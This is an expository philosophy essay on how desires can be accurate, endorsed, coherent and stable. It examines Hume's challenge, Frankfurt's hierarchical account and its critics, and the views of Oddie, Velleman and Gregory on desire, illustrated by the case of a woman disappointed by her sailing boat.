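# How desires become stable and well-informed through reflection and experience

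## What does it mean for a desire to be stable and well-informed?

A desire is the state of mind of someone who wants something, such as a cup of tea, a different job or her children's safety. After people learn more about what they want, or get it, they may keep the desire, drop it or find that it has turned into a different one. Philosophers disagree about how this happens, and above all about whether a desire can be mistaken in anything like the way a belief can. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed accounts on which desires can be judged against the facts about their objects. Harry Frankfurt focused instead on whether a person endorses the desire that moves her.

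Suppose Ruth, an accountant, has wanted a small sailing boat for six years and pictures long quiet afternoons on the water. At forty-four she buys one. The boat is sound and the price was fair, but owning it is not as she pictured. She spends most of her first season scraping the hull, pumping out the bilge and sitting in the cabin until the rain stops. On the two really fine afternoons, she feels sick.

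A desire is accurate if it rests on a correct picture of its object, including how satisfying the object would be, and Ruth's desire to sail did not. She did endorse the desire, meaning that she stood behind it as her own. Frankfurt explained endorsement through second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, and Ruth liked being someone who wanted to sail. The desire may or may not last. She may sell the boat in October and never think of sailing again, or she may find herself reading tide tables in February. The desire also conflicts in part with others she has. She wants to spend Saturdays with her daughter and pay off the mortgage early, and the boat takes some of the time and money she needs for these.

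A desire can get almost any mixture of answers to these four questions. A man who has smoked for thirty years knows very well what the next cigarette will be like and wishes he did not want it, so his desire may be accurate even though he does not endorse it. Ruth endorsed her desire for a boat, but it was inaccurate. If she had never found the money, she might have gone on wanting one until she died. It seems wrong to call such a lasting desire stable, because nothing would have tested it. A stable desire persists under further information, experience and reflection.

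A desire also doesn't become unstable every time the feeling weakens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of someone who wants a child to do well and acts on that more readily when he is cheerful and wide awake than when he is low or sleepy. His desire for the child's welfare is hardly weaker at those times. A desire can also persist for weeks without the person thinking about it, as Ruth's did every tax season.

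It is easiest to examine whether desires fit together by looking at preferences. A desire is an attitude to one thing, whereas a preference evaluates one item relative to another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on preferences. Suppose Ruth prefers a boat to a garden and a garden to a new kitchen. This ranking doesn't show how much more she wants the boat. But suppose she can choose between the garden for certain and a lottery that gives her the boat with probability *p* and the kitchen otherwise. If she is indifferent between them when *p* is 0.8, the garden lies four-fifths of the way up her scale from kitchen to boat. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that choices that meet a few consistency conditions always yield a scale of this kind. If Ruth also preferred the kitchen to the boat, no scale could represent her preferences, because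 each item would need a higher number than the next and the last would need a higher number than the first. Her preferences could be fully coherent even if she were mistaken about what all three options are like. Schulz (2015), in *Preferences vs. Desires*, thought that philosophers had overlooked the question of whether preferences or desires are more basic.

What follows from a mistake also depends on whether a desire is intrinsic or instrumental. Ruth's desire to sail is intrinsic because she wants to sail for its own sake. Her desire for a berth in the marina is instrumental, since she wants one only because a boat has to be kept somewhere. Many desires are both, and people cannot always tell which kind they have. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) describes a father who very much wants to see top marks on his son's report card. His desire may be wholly instrumental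 even though he would have to think for a while to work out what the marks are for. An instrumental desire can obviously go wrong, because the means may not lead to the end, but it is much less obvious how an intrinsic desire could go wrong.

### What a desire is

The answer depends partly on what kind of state a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to act. On this theory, a person who wants a boat is disposed to do whatever they believe is likely to get them one. The condition about belief excludes tics, since a woman's tendency to stutter is not in itself a desire to stutter. Critics object that people also seem to want things that no action could bring about, such as never to have been born.

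On a rival theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson supports this theory by imagining creatures that cannot act but would be glad about some things and sorry about others, and so seem to have desires. But pleasure seems to be an effect of getting what one wants, and an effect is distinct from its cause.

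Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to desire something is for it to appear good to you. They mean an appearance closer to perception than to judgement, so a thing can appear good to a person who firmly believes it is not. Rats are a puzzle for this theory because they seem to want to get away from cats but do not seem to represent anything as good.

Timothy Schroeder draws on neuroscience to argue that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process that he traces to the brain's dopamine system. His theory has the odd consequence that a creature unable to move or feel could still want sunny days, provided it could represent and learn in the right way. The theory also differs from Railton's learning account, on which a desire involves an expectation that experience can meet or disappoint. Other philosophers don't choose between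 these accounts and count any state with enough of these features as a desire.

Warren Quinn, another American philosopher, devised a case that challenges the action-based theory. In *Putting rationality in its place* (1993), he imagines that whenever he sees a radio that is off, he tries to turn it on, even though he doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss add in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action* that this is not a reflex, because the man's beliefs guide what he does. He enters a room if he thinks there are radios in it, but stays out if he thinks they are wired up with explosives. He therefore meets the careful version of the action-based definition, yet he feels no pull towards a radio that is on and sees nothing good in it.

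Quinn was sure that such a state gives the man no reason, not even a weak one, to turn on a radio, but he was not sure whether to call it a desire. Smithies and Weiss are sure it is not a desire, because all basic desires, those that rest on no further belief or desire, provide reasons, and the man has none. Quinn thought the man lacked the thought that something good would come of the act. Smithies and Weiss think he lacks any disposition to feel attracted. They argue that a hungry animal has a reason to look for food without thinking that any good will come of it, and that the man would have no more reason to turn on radios if he came to believe, for no reason, that they ought to be on.

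Someone who favours the action-based theory can consistently deny that basic desires always provide reasons, and say that the man has a desire, though a pointless one. But whether we call his state a desire hardly matters to the question about accuracy. He has never thought or felt anything about what it would be like for the radio to be on, so having it on cannot disappoint him in the way the boat could disappoint Ruth. If desires can be accurate or inaccurate, they must involve more than he has.

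Heathwood similarly distinguishes two senses of "want", being disposed to try to get a thing and being genuinely attracted to it. His example is a smoker who gives up. Every day for a month, the man wants most of all not to smoke, and he succeeds, but he is miserable because he is still attracted to cigarettes. He could truthfully say that he most wants to smoke or that he most wants not to, and these two wants may differ in how lasting and well-informed they are.

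### Hume's challenge

The classic argument that desires cannot be inaccurate comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). A belief is false when it copies the world inaccurately, but Hume argued that a "passion", his term for emotions as well as desires, is not a copy of anything, so it cannot conflict with truth or reason. When he is angry, he wrote, he refers to another object no more "than when I am thirsty, or sick, or more than five foot high".

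Hume allowed that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a false belief that something exists, or if the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he added, only the judgement is strictly unreasonable, not the passion. Where neither mistake is present, he held that no preference is contrary to reason, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

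Hume could easily have described Ruth. His own example is a fruit that he longs for because he thinks it delicious. Someone convinces him that he is wrong, and "my longing ceases". The example does not quite fit his two senses, since the fruit exists and he has made no mistake about how to get it. He is wrong about what it is like. To make it fit, one has to say that the delicious taste is the thing that does not exist, or that he wanted the fruit only as a means to pleasure. Either way, Hume grants that desires can depend on a picture of their objects and can disappear with it, and denies only that the picture is any part of the desire.

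Hume also thought that passions give way "without any opposition" the moment a person sees the mistake, which was surely too optimistic. Smithies and Weiss point to recalcitrant desires, in which someone feels attracted to something she knows has no value. Hume could reply that any remaining attraction does not rest on a false belief and so cannot be criticized. That reply is consistent, but it means that a well-informed desire, for Hume, could never be more than a desire accompanied by true beliefs.

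Hume did not take the experience of talking oneself out of a desire as evidence for the power of reason. He thought some desires, such as kindness to children or a general appetite for good, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. If Ruth decides one evening that keeping her boat is foolish and sells it, on Hume's account one desire has overcome another.

### Direction of fit

Later followers of Hume usually put the contrast in terms of direction of fit. The idea goes back to the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who imagined a man shopping from a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list differs from what is in the basket, the detective has made a mistake. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that he alters his list, whereas the shopper alters the contents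 of the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list in that they should match the world, while desires are like the shopper's in that they call for the world to match them. "Accurate desire" sounds odd because a desire is not mistaken when the world does not match it. Ruth, for example, was not in error when she wanted a boat for six years without having one.

The image has proved hard to turn into a definition. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed that a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception to the contrary, whereas a desire that it be so tends to endure and to move her to bring it about. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, found exceptions to both claims. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. The definition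 could be limited to perceptions the person accepts, but accepting a perception already means believing it, so the definition would presuppose what it was meant to explain. In their example of desire, Sue really wants the 49ers to win, but her desire disappears when the team starts to lose.

Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, prefers to explain the difference between beliefs and desires by the norms for how each ought to relate to other things. Sobel and Copp expect trouble for that approach too, since its proponents must also specify, without using the notion of belief, which state is supposed to make a belief appropriate. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, count the claim that the world should conform to desires as a dogma.

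Even as a rough image, direction of fit allows for Ruth's mistake. A shopper may write down baking soda when the cake needs baking powder. His basket then matches his list, and he will discover the error only when he takes the cake out of the oven. Ruth wanted a boat and has a boat, so her desire matches the world, and her mistake lies in what led her to want one.

One could resist this description by saying that Ruth never wanted just any boat. She wanted one that came with quiet afternoons, she did not get it, and her only error was to believe that this purchase would provide it. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a woman who wants tea may protest that she has not got what she wanted if the tea is stale or laced with arsenic. Hume could accept this account of Ruth. But the same reply is available after any disappointment, and it fits badly with the six years in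 which Ruth would have told anyone who asked that she wanted a boat. The disagreement is over whether the picture is a belief separate from the desire, as Hume thought, or part of the desire itself, as it is for Railton and for those who think that desires represent their objects as good.

### Reflection and exposure

Wherever the picture belongs, Ruth could have found out sooner that it was wrong, either by reflection (thinking over what one already knows) or by exposure (gaining new facts or experience).

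Reflection would have made her desire for a boat better informed. She already knew that she had been ill on every ferry she had ever boarded, and she knew how she used her Saturdays, but she had never considered either fact when she pictured a quiet afternoon on the water. She could not have learned other relevant facts by reflection alone. She could have found the cost of a berth on the marina's price list, and she would have learned a good deal more by crewing on somebody else's boat for a week in April.

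Smithies and Weiss point out that a person can know by reflection whether the prospect of retirement attracts her now, but not whether she will enjoy it. Retirement may bore her when it comes, just as she may enjoy a party she had been dreading. They argue that if people must be able to recognise their reasons on reflection, then reasons have to come from attraction and not from future enjoyment. The same point raises a problem for the accuracy of desires, which depends in large part on whether the person will enjoy what she wants, and she cannot know that by reflection.

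Roughly, reflection settles two of the four questions, endorsement and fit, and exposure settles accuracy. Ruth could not have judged by reflection alone, though, how badly a boat would fit with the rest of what she wanted, because until she owned one she had no idea how many Saturdays it would take. Exposure also teaches little to someone who does not think about it. Another owner might sit through three wet seasons in the same cabin and blame the weather every time.

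## What does Frankfurt's hierarchical account say?

Ruth could have worked out at her kitchen table whether she was glad that she wanted to sail. Frankfurt based a theory of the will on people's capacity to endorse or reject their own desires in this way. He published it in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Gary Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982) next to his own objection to it.

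Frankfurt wanted to know what makes a creature a person. He thought human beings were the only animals that want to have certain desires and to be without others. Some other animals seem to choose and deliberate, so he doubted that those abilities make a creature a person. He defined a person by the structure of its will rather than by its species, so a member of another species could be a person, and some human beings might not be.

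### Orders of desire

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it. Frankfurt uses the term broadly, so a woman can want to do something even if the prospect stirs no feeling in her, she believes she doesn't want to do it, or she would rather die than do it. He reserves the word "will" for an effective desire, one that moves her all the way to action or would do so if she acted. Her will may differ from her intention, since she can firmly intend one thing and do another when the time comes.

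To illustrate second-order desires, Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them better if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to want the drug but has no wish to take it, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he could not take it even if the craving came.

A second-order volition is the further desire that a particular desire be one's will. Frankfurt imagines a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be what drives him. He must already have some desire to concentrate, since he wants that desire to be effective, whereas the doctor may have no desire for the drug at all. Ruth had a second-order volition if she wanted her love of sailing, rather than a wish to impress her brother, to be what took her to the boatyard with her chequebook.

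Frankfurt uses the term "wanton" for an agent who has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. All non-human animals with desires are wantons, as are very young children and perhaps some adults. Most people probably act wantonly some of the time. A wanton may calculate with great care how to get what he wants, but he never considers which of his desires he would like to act on. Frankfurt admits that it is "somewhat arbitrary" not to call a creature a person if it has second-order desires but no second-order volitions.

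### The unwilling, wanton and willing addicts

Frankfurt illustrates the distinction with two drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to their cravings. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to overcome it. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he has a second-order volition to act on the desire to refrain. Through this volition he identifies with that desire and withdraws from the desire to take the drug. He can therefore meaningfully say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own, although the craving is literally his.

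The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires, but he has no preference about which one prevails, so he cannot win or lose the struggle between them. He will be partly frustrated whichever desire proves stronger.

Freedom of action is roughly the freedom to do what one wants. Frankfurt defines freedom of the will by analogy as the freedom to want what one wants to want. The unwilling addict lacks it because the desire that moves him is not the one he wants to move him. The wanton addict also lacks it, but because he has no view about what his will should be.

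Frankfurt then describes a willing addict, who has the same irresistible craving but is delighted with it. If the craving began to fade, he would do what he could to bring it back. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whether he wanted it to or not. Yet Frankfurt says that he takes the drug freely and of his own free will, since the craving also moves him because he wants it to. Frankfurt adds that he may be morally responsible for taking it. On this view, responsibility does not require that the person could have had a different will.

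Scanlon points out in *Reasons and Passions* (2002) that the unwilling addict is not responsible for taking the drug and also suffers from a lack of freedom that is bad from his own point of view, whereas for the willing addict responsibility and this lack of freedom are separate matters. Frankfurt does not specifically say whether the wanton addict is responsible. But he wrote in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005) that a creature needs higher-order attitudes to become a responsible person at all, which suggests that the wanton addict is not one.

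In the same lectures, Frankfurt describes a father who loves his son and is horrified by a sudden desire to shoot him. Smithies and Weiss, who hold that every basic desire provides a reason, would have to say either that the father has some weak reason to shoot or that this is not really a basic desire. Frankfurt says that the father has the desire but no reason at all to act on it. In his view, a desire first of all gives a person the problem of whether to accept it as a candidate for satisfaction or shut it out.

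Shutting a desire out may not stop it from belonging to the person. Scanlon imagines a husband who has no doubt that his wife's feelings matter but never thinks of them when he makes plans unless he reminds himself to. She might be grateful for the effort and still reasonably regret that he needs to make it. His inattention is a fact about him, even though he rejects it. Frankfurt can accept this, since he allows that a rejected desire is still literally the person's own, but it limits what he can mean by calling such a desire alien.

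### Why stop at the second order?

People can also be at odds with their second-order desires. A woman with a strict upbringing may want to dance, want to be rid of that desire, and wish she were not so ashamed of wanting to dance. If a second-order desire settles which first-order desire is hers, something must give it that authority. A third-order desire could support it, but that desire would then need support from a fourth, and so on without end.

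Frankfurt saw the difficulty in 1971. He wrote that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep a person from endlessly forming desires of higher orders, but he also thought she could stop without being arbitrary. When someone identifies decisively with a desire, he said, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants to concentrate and has no reservations can properly answer, when asked whether he wants to want to want to concentrate, that the question does not arise.

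Watson replied in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is only another desire. It gives the woman who wants to dance a third conflicting desire, but still no reason to side with any of them. She might not care which of her second-order desires prevails, which would make her a wanton one level up. A "decisive" commitment is arbitrary if it is only a refusal to ask further questions. If it is something more, then the commitment gives a desire its special standing, and the hierarchy is unnecessary because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

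Watson thought that a person's values must determine which desires are truly their own. To value something is to think it good or worth pursuing, and people can want what they do not value at all. His examples are a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither thinks the act is even slightly worth doing. Watson also contrasts a man who chooses celibacy but sees some value in sex with a man who thinks that his sexual desires are the work of the devil. Only the first man thinks he is giving up something of value.

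Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that she would, in a cool and honest moment, say make for a good life. In his view, she normally begins by asking what is most worth doing, and her second-order volitions follow from her answer. For example, she wants her desire to finish her tax return to prevail over her desire to go to bed because she has judged that finishing it is more worthwhile. Watson argues that the regress ends with her values because, although she can reject some of them from the standpoint of others, she would have no standpoint left if she stepped back from all of them at once.

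### Decision and satisfaction

Frankfurt returned to the regress in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987). As Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (2016), Frankfurt conceded that his earlier talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" but still denied that such commitment was arbitrary. He compared it to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures could check the total, then check the check, and so on forever. She stops when her results agree and she has no reason to expect another check to turn out differently. Frankfurt thought people could stop evaluating their desires on the same grounds.

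The comparison supports Watson at least as much as Frankfurt. Agreement between sums is a good reason to stop adding because the column has a correct total, and agreement is evidence of having found it. Agreement among a person's attitudes can be evidence of something further only if there is a correct answer about which desire to make her own. But then she must be trying to judge what that answer is, which sounds very much like Watson's view.

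Frankfurt gave decision a second role, to change where a conflict lies. He describes a man who wants to congratulate an acquaintance on a success but also notices a spiteful wish to injure him. When the man decides for the friendly desire, the spite may well remain, but the conflict is now between the man and his spite rather than between two of his desires. A person is wholehearted when he endorses a desire without division at the higher levels.

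Scanlon noticed that over twenty-five years Frankfurt moved from asking when people are responsible for what they do to describing an ideal of psychic health. This probably explains why Frankfurt could value the absence of conflict for itself, and not only as a sign that the person had chosen well. The philosopher David Velleman doubted that this ideal was healthy. He discussed Sigmund Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but repressed the hatred. Velleman thought the man became ill from trying to disown the hatred, not from having mixed feelings. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a feeling from consciousness, whereas a person can reject a desire while being fully aware of it. This is a fair answer about repression, but Peeters objects that the spiteful man is still spiteful and may be mistaking a flattering picture of himself for the whole of himself.

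By *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt was explaining identification through what he called satisfaction. On the definition Peeters quotes, a person is satisfied when nothing in her mind as a whole inclines her to change its state. A decision or a desire is a further attitude, so one can always ask what the person thinks of it. Satisfaction stops this regress because having no inclination to change anything is not a further attitude. If Ruth wants to sail, wants that desire to move her, and has no inclination to change either desire, she needs no third-order desire to support them.

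It is less clear that satisfaction gives her second-order volition any authority. Suppose a man long ago came to want to be moved by his desire to drink, and is now too depressed to want anything about himself to be different. He meets the definition of satisfaction as well as Ruth does. The wanton addict, too, has no inclination to change which of his desires is strongest. Ruth, unlike the wanton, has a second-order volition, but she may relate to it exactly as he relates to his craving.

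A natural repair is to require that a person be calm because she has looked at her desires and found them acceptable. If "acceptable" means that she judges them worth having, the account relies on Watson's values after all. If it means only that she sees what they are and is not disturbed, she makes no judgement of worth, but the depressed man may also meet the requirement. In his 2004 lectures Frankfurt took the weaker option, saying that people may consent to their desires with approval or "in weary resignation", and that the desires become theirs either way. So satisfaction can stop the regress without a judgement of value, but when Frankfurt calls a desire someone's own, he may mean little more than that she has stopped contesting it.

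### Caring and love

Frankfurt did not think a judgement of value could play the role Watson gave it. People recognise that many activities are worthwhile but reasonably take no interest in them because they do not fit into their lives. Ruth might agree that playing the cello is more worthwhile than sailing and still have no reason to take it up.

In Frankfurt's later view, caring matters more. Someone who wants to flick a crumb off the table may be content to act on that desire, but she would not mind if it disappeared before she acted. When she cares about something, she wants to keep wanting it. She feels that neglecting the desire would be a lapse, and she is disposed to revive it if it starts to fade.

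Love, as Frankfurt uses the word, is a kind of caring that people cannot begin or end at will. The lover cares about the good of what she loves for its own sake and would accept no substitute. Frankfurt's main example is parents. Their children seem valuable to them because they love them, and this love does not usually come from noticing that the children are exceptional. Love can have almost any cause and needs no reason, but it gives the lover reasons to act. If a father believes that some action would help his daughter, he does not need to ask whether he has a reason to do it.

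Frankfurt supports this with another regress. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, since some differences are trivial. So nobody can tell whether a thing is important without already knowing which differences are important. He concludes that the question can end only with what the person in fact cares about. But someone who believes that agony is bad in itself can reply that the regress ends with agony, because a difference in the amount of agony is important without anything further to make it so. Frankfurt's argument shows that importance must start somewhere, but it doesn't show that importance starts with caring.

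### Bratman's challenge

The philosopher Michael Bratman is sympathetic to the hierarchical account, but in *A Desire of One's Own* (2003) he considered a serious challenge to it. People normally form higher-order attitudes by thinking about what is worth doing, so perhaps the judgement of worth makes a desire their own, and the higher-order attitude merely follows from that judgement. Bratman called this a Platonic challenge, and Watson had also traced his distinction between valuing and desiring to Plato.

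As Sayre-McCord and Smith explain in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, Bratman holds that a desire is a person's own when she has a higher-order intention or policy of treating it as providing reasons. Such policies organise what she thinks and does over long stretches of her life, so they have a better claim than a passing desire to count as her point of view. Bratman grants that something has gone wrong with a person whose higher-order attitudes have no connection to what she thinks good, but he denies that her judgement about what is good must therefore be what makes a desire hers.

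Judgements of worth often leave matters open, which supports Bratman's view. Scanlon observes that a person may have good reason to pursue any one of several careers, and that once she adopts one, she has reasons she did not have before. A student might think law and medicine equally worthwhile and choose medicine. Although she did not choose it because she judged it better, in a few years it will be more her own than law ever was.

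Sayre-McCord and Smith are not convinced. If someone could have such a policy while believing that the desire provides no reason, it is hard to see why treating it as if it did would make the desire hers in any important sense. If the policy requires believing that the desire provides a reason, they suspect that the policy amounts to the judgement Bratman hoped to do without. That inference seems too quick, because the student believes the same of law but has no policy of pursuing it. The policy may require the belief and something more. Accepting that the belief is necessary would still be a large concession to Watson, and Frankfurt would not make that concession about love.

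### What stability amounts to

Frankfurt thinks a desire can be stable both at a given moment and over time. It is stable at a given moment if it is the desire the person wants to act on and she has no higher-order desire that opposes it. It is stable over time if she cares about its object and therefore works to keep the desire alive. A wholehearted lover cannot bring herself to take steps that might weaken her love, because no part of her is interested in being free of it.

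None of this guarantees that a desire would survive better information, and caring about something may even make a person resist what she learns from experience. Suppose Ruth's wish to sail fades during a second wet summer. If she cares about sailing, she will regard this as a failing and may try to revive the wish. Yet losing interest may be a sensible response to what she has learned about sailing.

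The account also does not require true beliefs about the desired object at any step. A first-order desire can rest on any belief. In a footnote to the 1971 paper, Frankfurt allows that a person may form her second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. She can decide between her desires, or feel no inclination to change them, while she is wrong about the thing she wants. Love need not respond to any value in its object, real or imagined. Ruth's desire for a boat could have passed all of these tests on the morning she bought it.

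Frankfurt acknowledged that love may turn out to be misguided, because its object is not what the lover thought or because loving it demands more than she had supposed, and he wrote that people ought to watch for this. In a footnote, he considered whether what is important to someone should also include what she would care about if she were properly acquainted with it. He left the question open and said that his view could accommodate this change. But on the view as he stated it, a misguided love is still the lover's own for as long as it lasts.

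Frankfurt also held that some defects in what people want are not mistakes. He agreed with Hume that a man who would destroy the world to save his finger from a scratch need not have reasoned badly, but still called him irrational, because no sane person could bring himself to make that choice. He thought that someone who loved death or suffering for its own sake would have a deformed will, even though that person would not have overlooked anything and no evidence could correct him.

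Sayre-McCord and Smith instead explain ownership by stability. They think an attitude is a person's own, in one important sense, because it is robust, meaning it would hold up under experience, new information and reflection. An alcoholic's desire to drink may be central to who she is even if she sincerely wishes it had no effect on what she does. They grant that Frankfurt may have described what it is to own a desire willingly. Robustness does not guarantee accuracy, however. Their example is a mother who will go on believing that her son is a responsible supermarket employee whatever anyone tells her, because she never based the belief on evidence.

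### Implanted attitudes

In the introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks about the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to like the lives it assigns them. They might have second-order volitions and act on the desires they want to act on. Unlike the unwilling addict, who struggles against his craving, they have no attitude left that could lead them to resist. Frankfurt's account also seems to give the wrong result if a hypnotist spends one evening implanting in Ruth a desire to sail, a wish to act on it and complete contentment with both.

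Frankfurt accepted the result, writing in 1971 that causes beyond a person's control, or even chance, might give her a free will, and that someone else might be morally responsible for her having it. If another man had deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, both men could be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. Frankfurt compared them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment and are each fully responsible for turning it on. In the 2004 lectures he disagreed with Aristotle, who held that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to produce them. Frankfurt thought this responsibility depends on whether people now take responsibility for their characters, not on how they came to have them.

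This reply is stronger than it may look. Nobody chooses the upbringing that gives them their first attitudes about their own desires, so a test that excluded every attitude with an outside cause would leave them with none. Watson admits that the objection applies equally to his own view, since a hypnotist could implant values too. Frankfurt can add that Ruth may well reject the desire when she learns where it came from, and that if she still endorses it, there may be little left to object to.

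But the hypnotist might also have removed her ability to mind. A father who takes his daughter sailing every summer influences what she wants, but unlike the hypnotist, he also gives her the chance to discover that she hates it. Frankfurt cannot appeal to that difference if the two women are now in the same state of mind, because the difference lies only in the past. For the same reason, on his account, Ruth's desire for a boat would be no more her own if she had formed it over six seasons of crewing on other people's boats instead of six years of daydreaming.

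## Can a desire be wrong about its object?

Crewing would at least have corrected Ruth's picture of sailing. That may affect whether her desire is a good one, even if it doesn't affect whether the desire is her own. In a modest sense, a desire is wrong if it depends on a false belief and would disappear with that belief. Hume accepted that desires can be wrong in this sense when he described losing his longing for the fruit. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, describes a vegan who wants some marshmallows but finds the thought of eating them repulsive as soon as she learns that they contain gelatine. Her only mistake was her belief about the marshmallows, and correcting it leaves no desire to criticise.

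The modest sense leaves out a good deal. A woman who knows that a third coffee before noon will make her feel sick may still want one. Her desire doesn't depend on a false belief, so it isn't wrong in the modest sense. Ruth may not have had a false belief either. If asked, she might well have said that sailing was mostly rain and maintenance, and then gone back to picturing quiet afternoons. But McCormack holds that desires depend on perceptions and imaginings as well as beliefs. If the modest sense covers imagined pictures too, Ruth's desire was wrong, though Hume could still say that the fault lay in the picture.

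The stronger claim is that a desire can itself be correct or incorrect. A belief is incorrect if it is false, even if the person reasoned carefully from everything she knew. Similarly, a desire might be incorrect even if the person pictured its object perfectly. The claim requires a standard that applies to desires because of the kind of state they are, as truth applies to beliefs, and the traditional candidate is goodness.

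### Desire as an appearance of good

In his chapter of *The Nature of Desire* (2017, edited by Lauria and Deonna), Oddie defends the view he shares with Stampe, that to desire something is for it to appear good. Both want to explain why wanting something seems to give a person some reason to pursue it, whereas the compulsion to turn on radios gives the man in Quinn's example none. Oddie contrasts this man with a woman who has the same compulsion but feels drawn to the prospect of a radio being on, and satisfied when it comes on. Given how things seem to her, it makes sense for her to reach for the switch.

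Oddie then supposes that a demon planted this desire in her. If there is nothing good about a radio's being on, her desire is an illusion. He compares it to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to people who know about the illusion, but this no longer gives them any reason to think the lines are unequal. Similarly, a radio's being on might still seem good to the woman after she learned about the demon.

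On this view, a desire is wrong about its object if the object seems good but is not. What seems good to a person can differ from what she believes is good. A drunk man may know that drink is distorting what appeals to him, and a reader may take a critic's word that a novel is good although nothing about it attracts her. Oddie thinks desires can serve as evidence about value because they are independent of beliefs about value in this way. Seeing a pink rose can support the belief that it is pink partly because seeing it is not just another belief, and he thinks a thing's seeming good can support the belief that it is good in the same way.

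Oddie leaves open what goodness is, so his view does not determine how often desires are wrong. If goodness is independent of what people want, presumably only some desires are accurate. If nothing is good, every desire is an illusion. If goodness depends entirely on what people desire, a desire has much less room for error. Someone who accepts Oddie's view therefore still needs an account of goodness to say whether Ruth's desire to sail was accurate.

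### Desire as a belief about reasons

On Alex Gregory's view, the error would be a false belief. As McCormack explains, Gregory thinks that to want to do something is to believe that one has a reason to do it, meaning that something counts in favour of it. Such a belief is a desire only if it involves some disposition to act, but it need not involve any particular feeling. On this view, if Ruth had no reason to sail, her desire to sail was false, because it was the belief that she had a reason. Hume's argument that a passion is not a copy of anything would then fail at the start, because a desire would represent something as being the case.

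### Wanting what one sees as bad

In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) denied that desires aim at the good in the way that beliefs aim at the truth. He pointed out that people also treat things as true when they assume or imagine them. A debater may assume a claim to see what follows from it, and a daydreamer may imagine that she is rich. Unlike them, a believer is trying to get the truth right, so she gives up the belief when evidence tells against it.

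Velleman then asked how desire differs from other favourable attitudes, such as wishing and hoping. People can wish for the impossible and hope for something that seems to have already happened, but he thought they could not desire either. He concluded that desire aims at what is attainable. He saw no similar grounds for thinking that it aims at what is really good.

Velleman's main evidence is that people can want things they think of as bad. Nobody can believe something as obviously false as that she is five inches taller than she is. If desire aimed at the good, it should be equally impossible to want something under the description "bad". Yet people in a playful mood want to do things they consider pointless, and people in a self-destructive mood want to harm themselves. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan resolves to make evil his good. Anscombe suggested that he might still see something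 good in this, the freedom of a will that does not submit. Velleman answered that this would make him "a rather sappy Satan". Velleman also describes being in such despair that he smashes crockery because it is an utterly worthless thing to do. If smashing it seemed good, even good for someone in despair, he would make a point of not doing it.

Stampe and Oddie can reply that smashing crockery appears good to the despairing man even though he judges it worthless, just as the lines look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. Velleman answers that to say the man finds the act attractive may mean only that it attracts him. A man who finds his dinner indigestible, likewise, may simply have a cramp and no attitude to the dinner. If "appears good" meant only "attracts", the example would not refute Stampe and Oddie, but attraction alone does not represent its object as being any way, so it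 could not be inaccurate. They need an appearance that involves more than attraction, and it is hard to say what that would be in the case of the crockery.

Gregory can give a different reply, because his view concerns reasons and not goodness. Velleman says that the man smashes the crockery for a reason, which includes his despair and the worthlessness of the act. Velleman denies only that a reason must present the act as good. So Gregory can say that the man wants to smash things because he believes he has a reason to. This reply works only if reasons need not come from anything good. It also does not account for someone who wants to hop all the way to the post office but would say, if asked, that there was no reason to do it.

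Velleman's argument leaves desires with a kind of standard, which is that their objects be attainable. That standard can't explain what was wrong with Ruth's desire, because the boat she wanted was attainable.

### How closely do desires follow the evidence?

Gregory argues that desires are beliefs, partly because desires respond to evidence. A woman wants a coffee, remembers that it would be her third before noon, works out that it would make her feel sick, and stops wanting it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, two lines of equal length still look unequal to people who know they are equal. Gregory argues that appearances persist whatever people conclude, so desires cannot be appearances.

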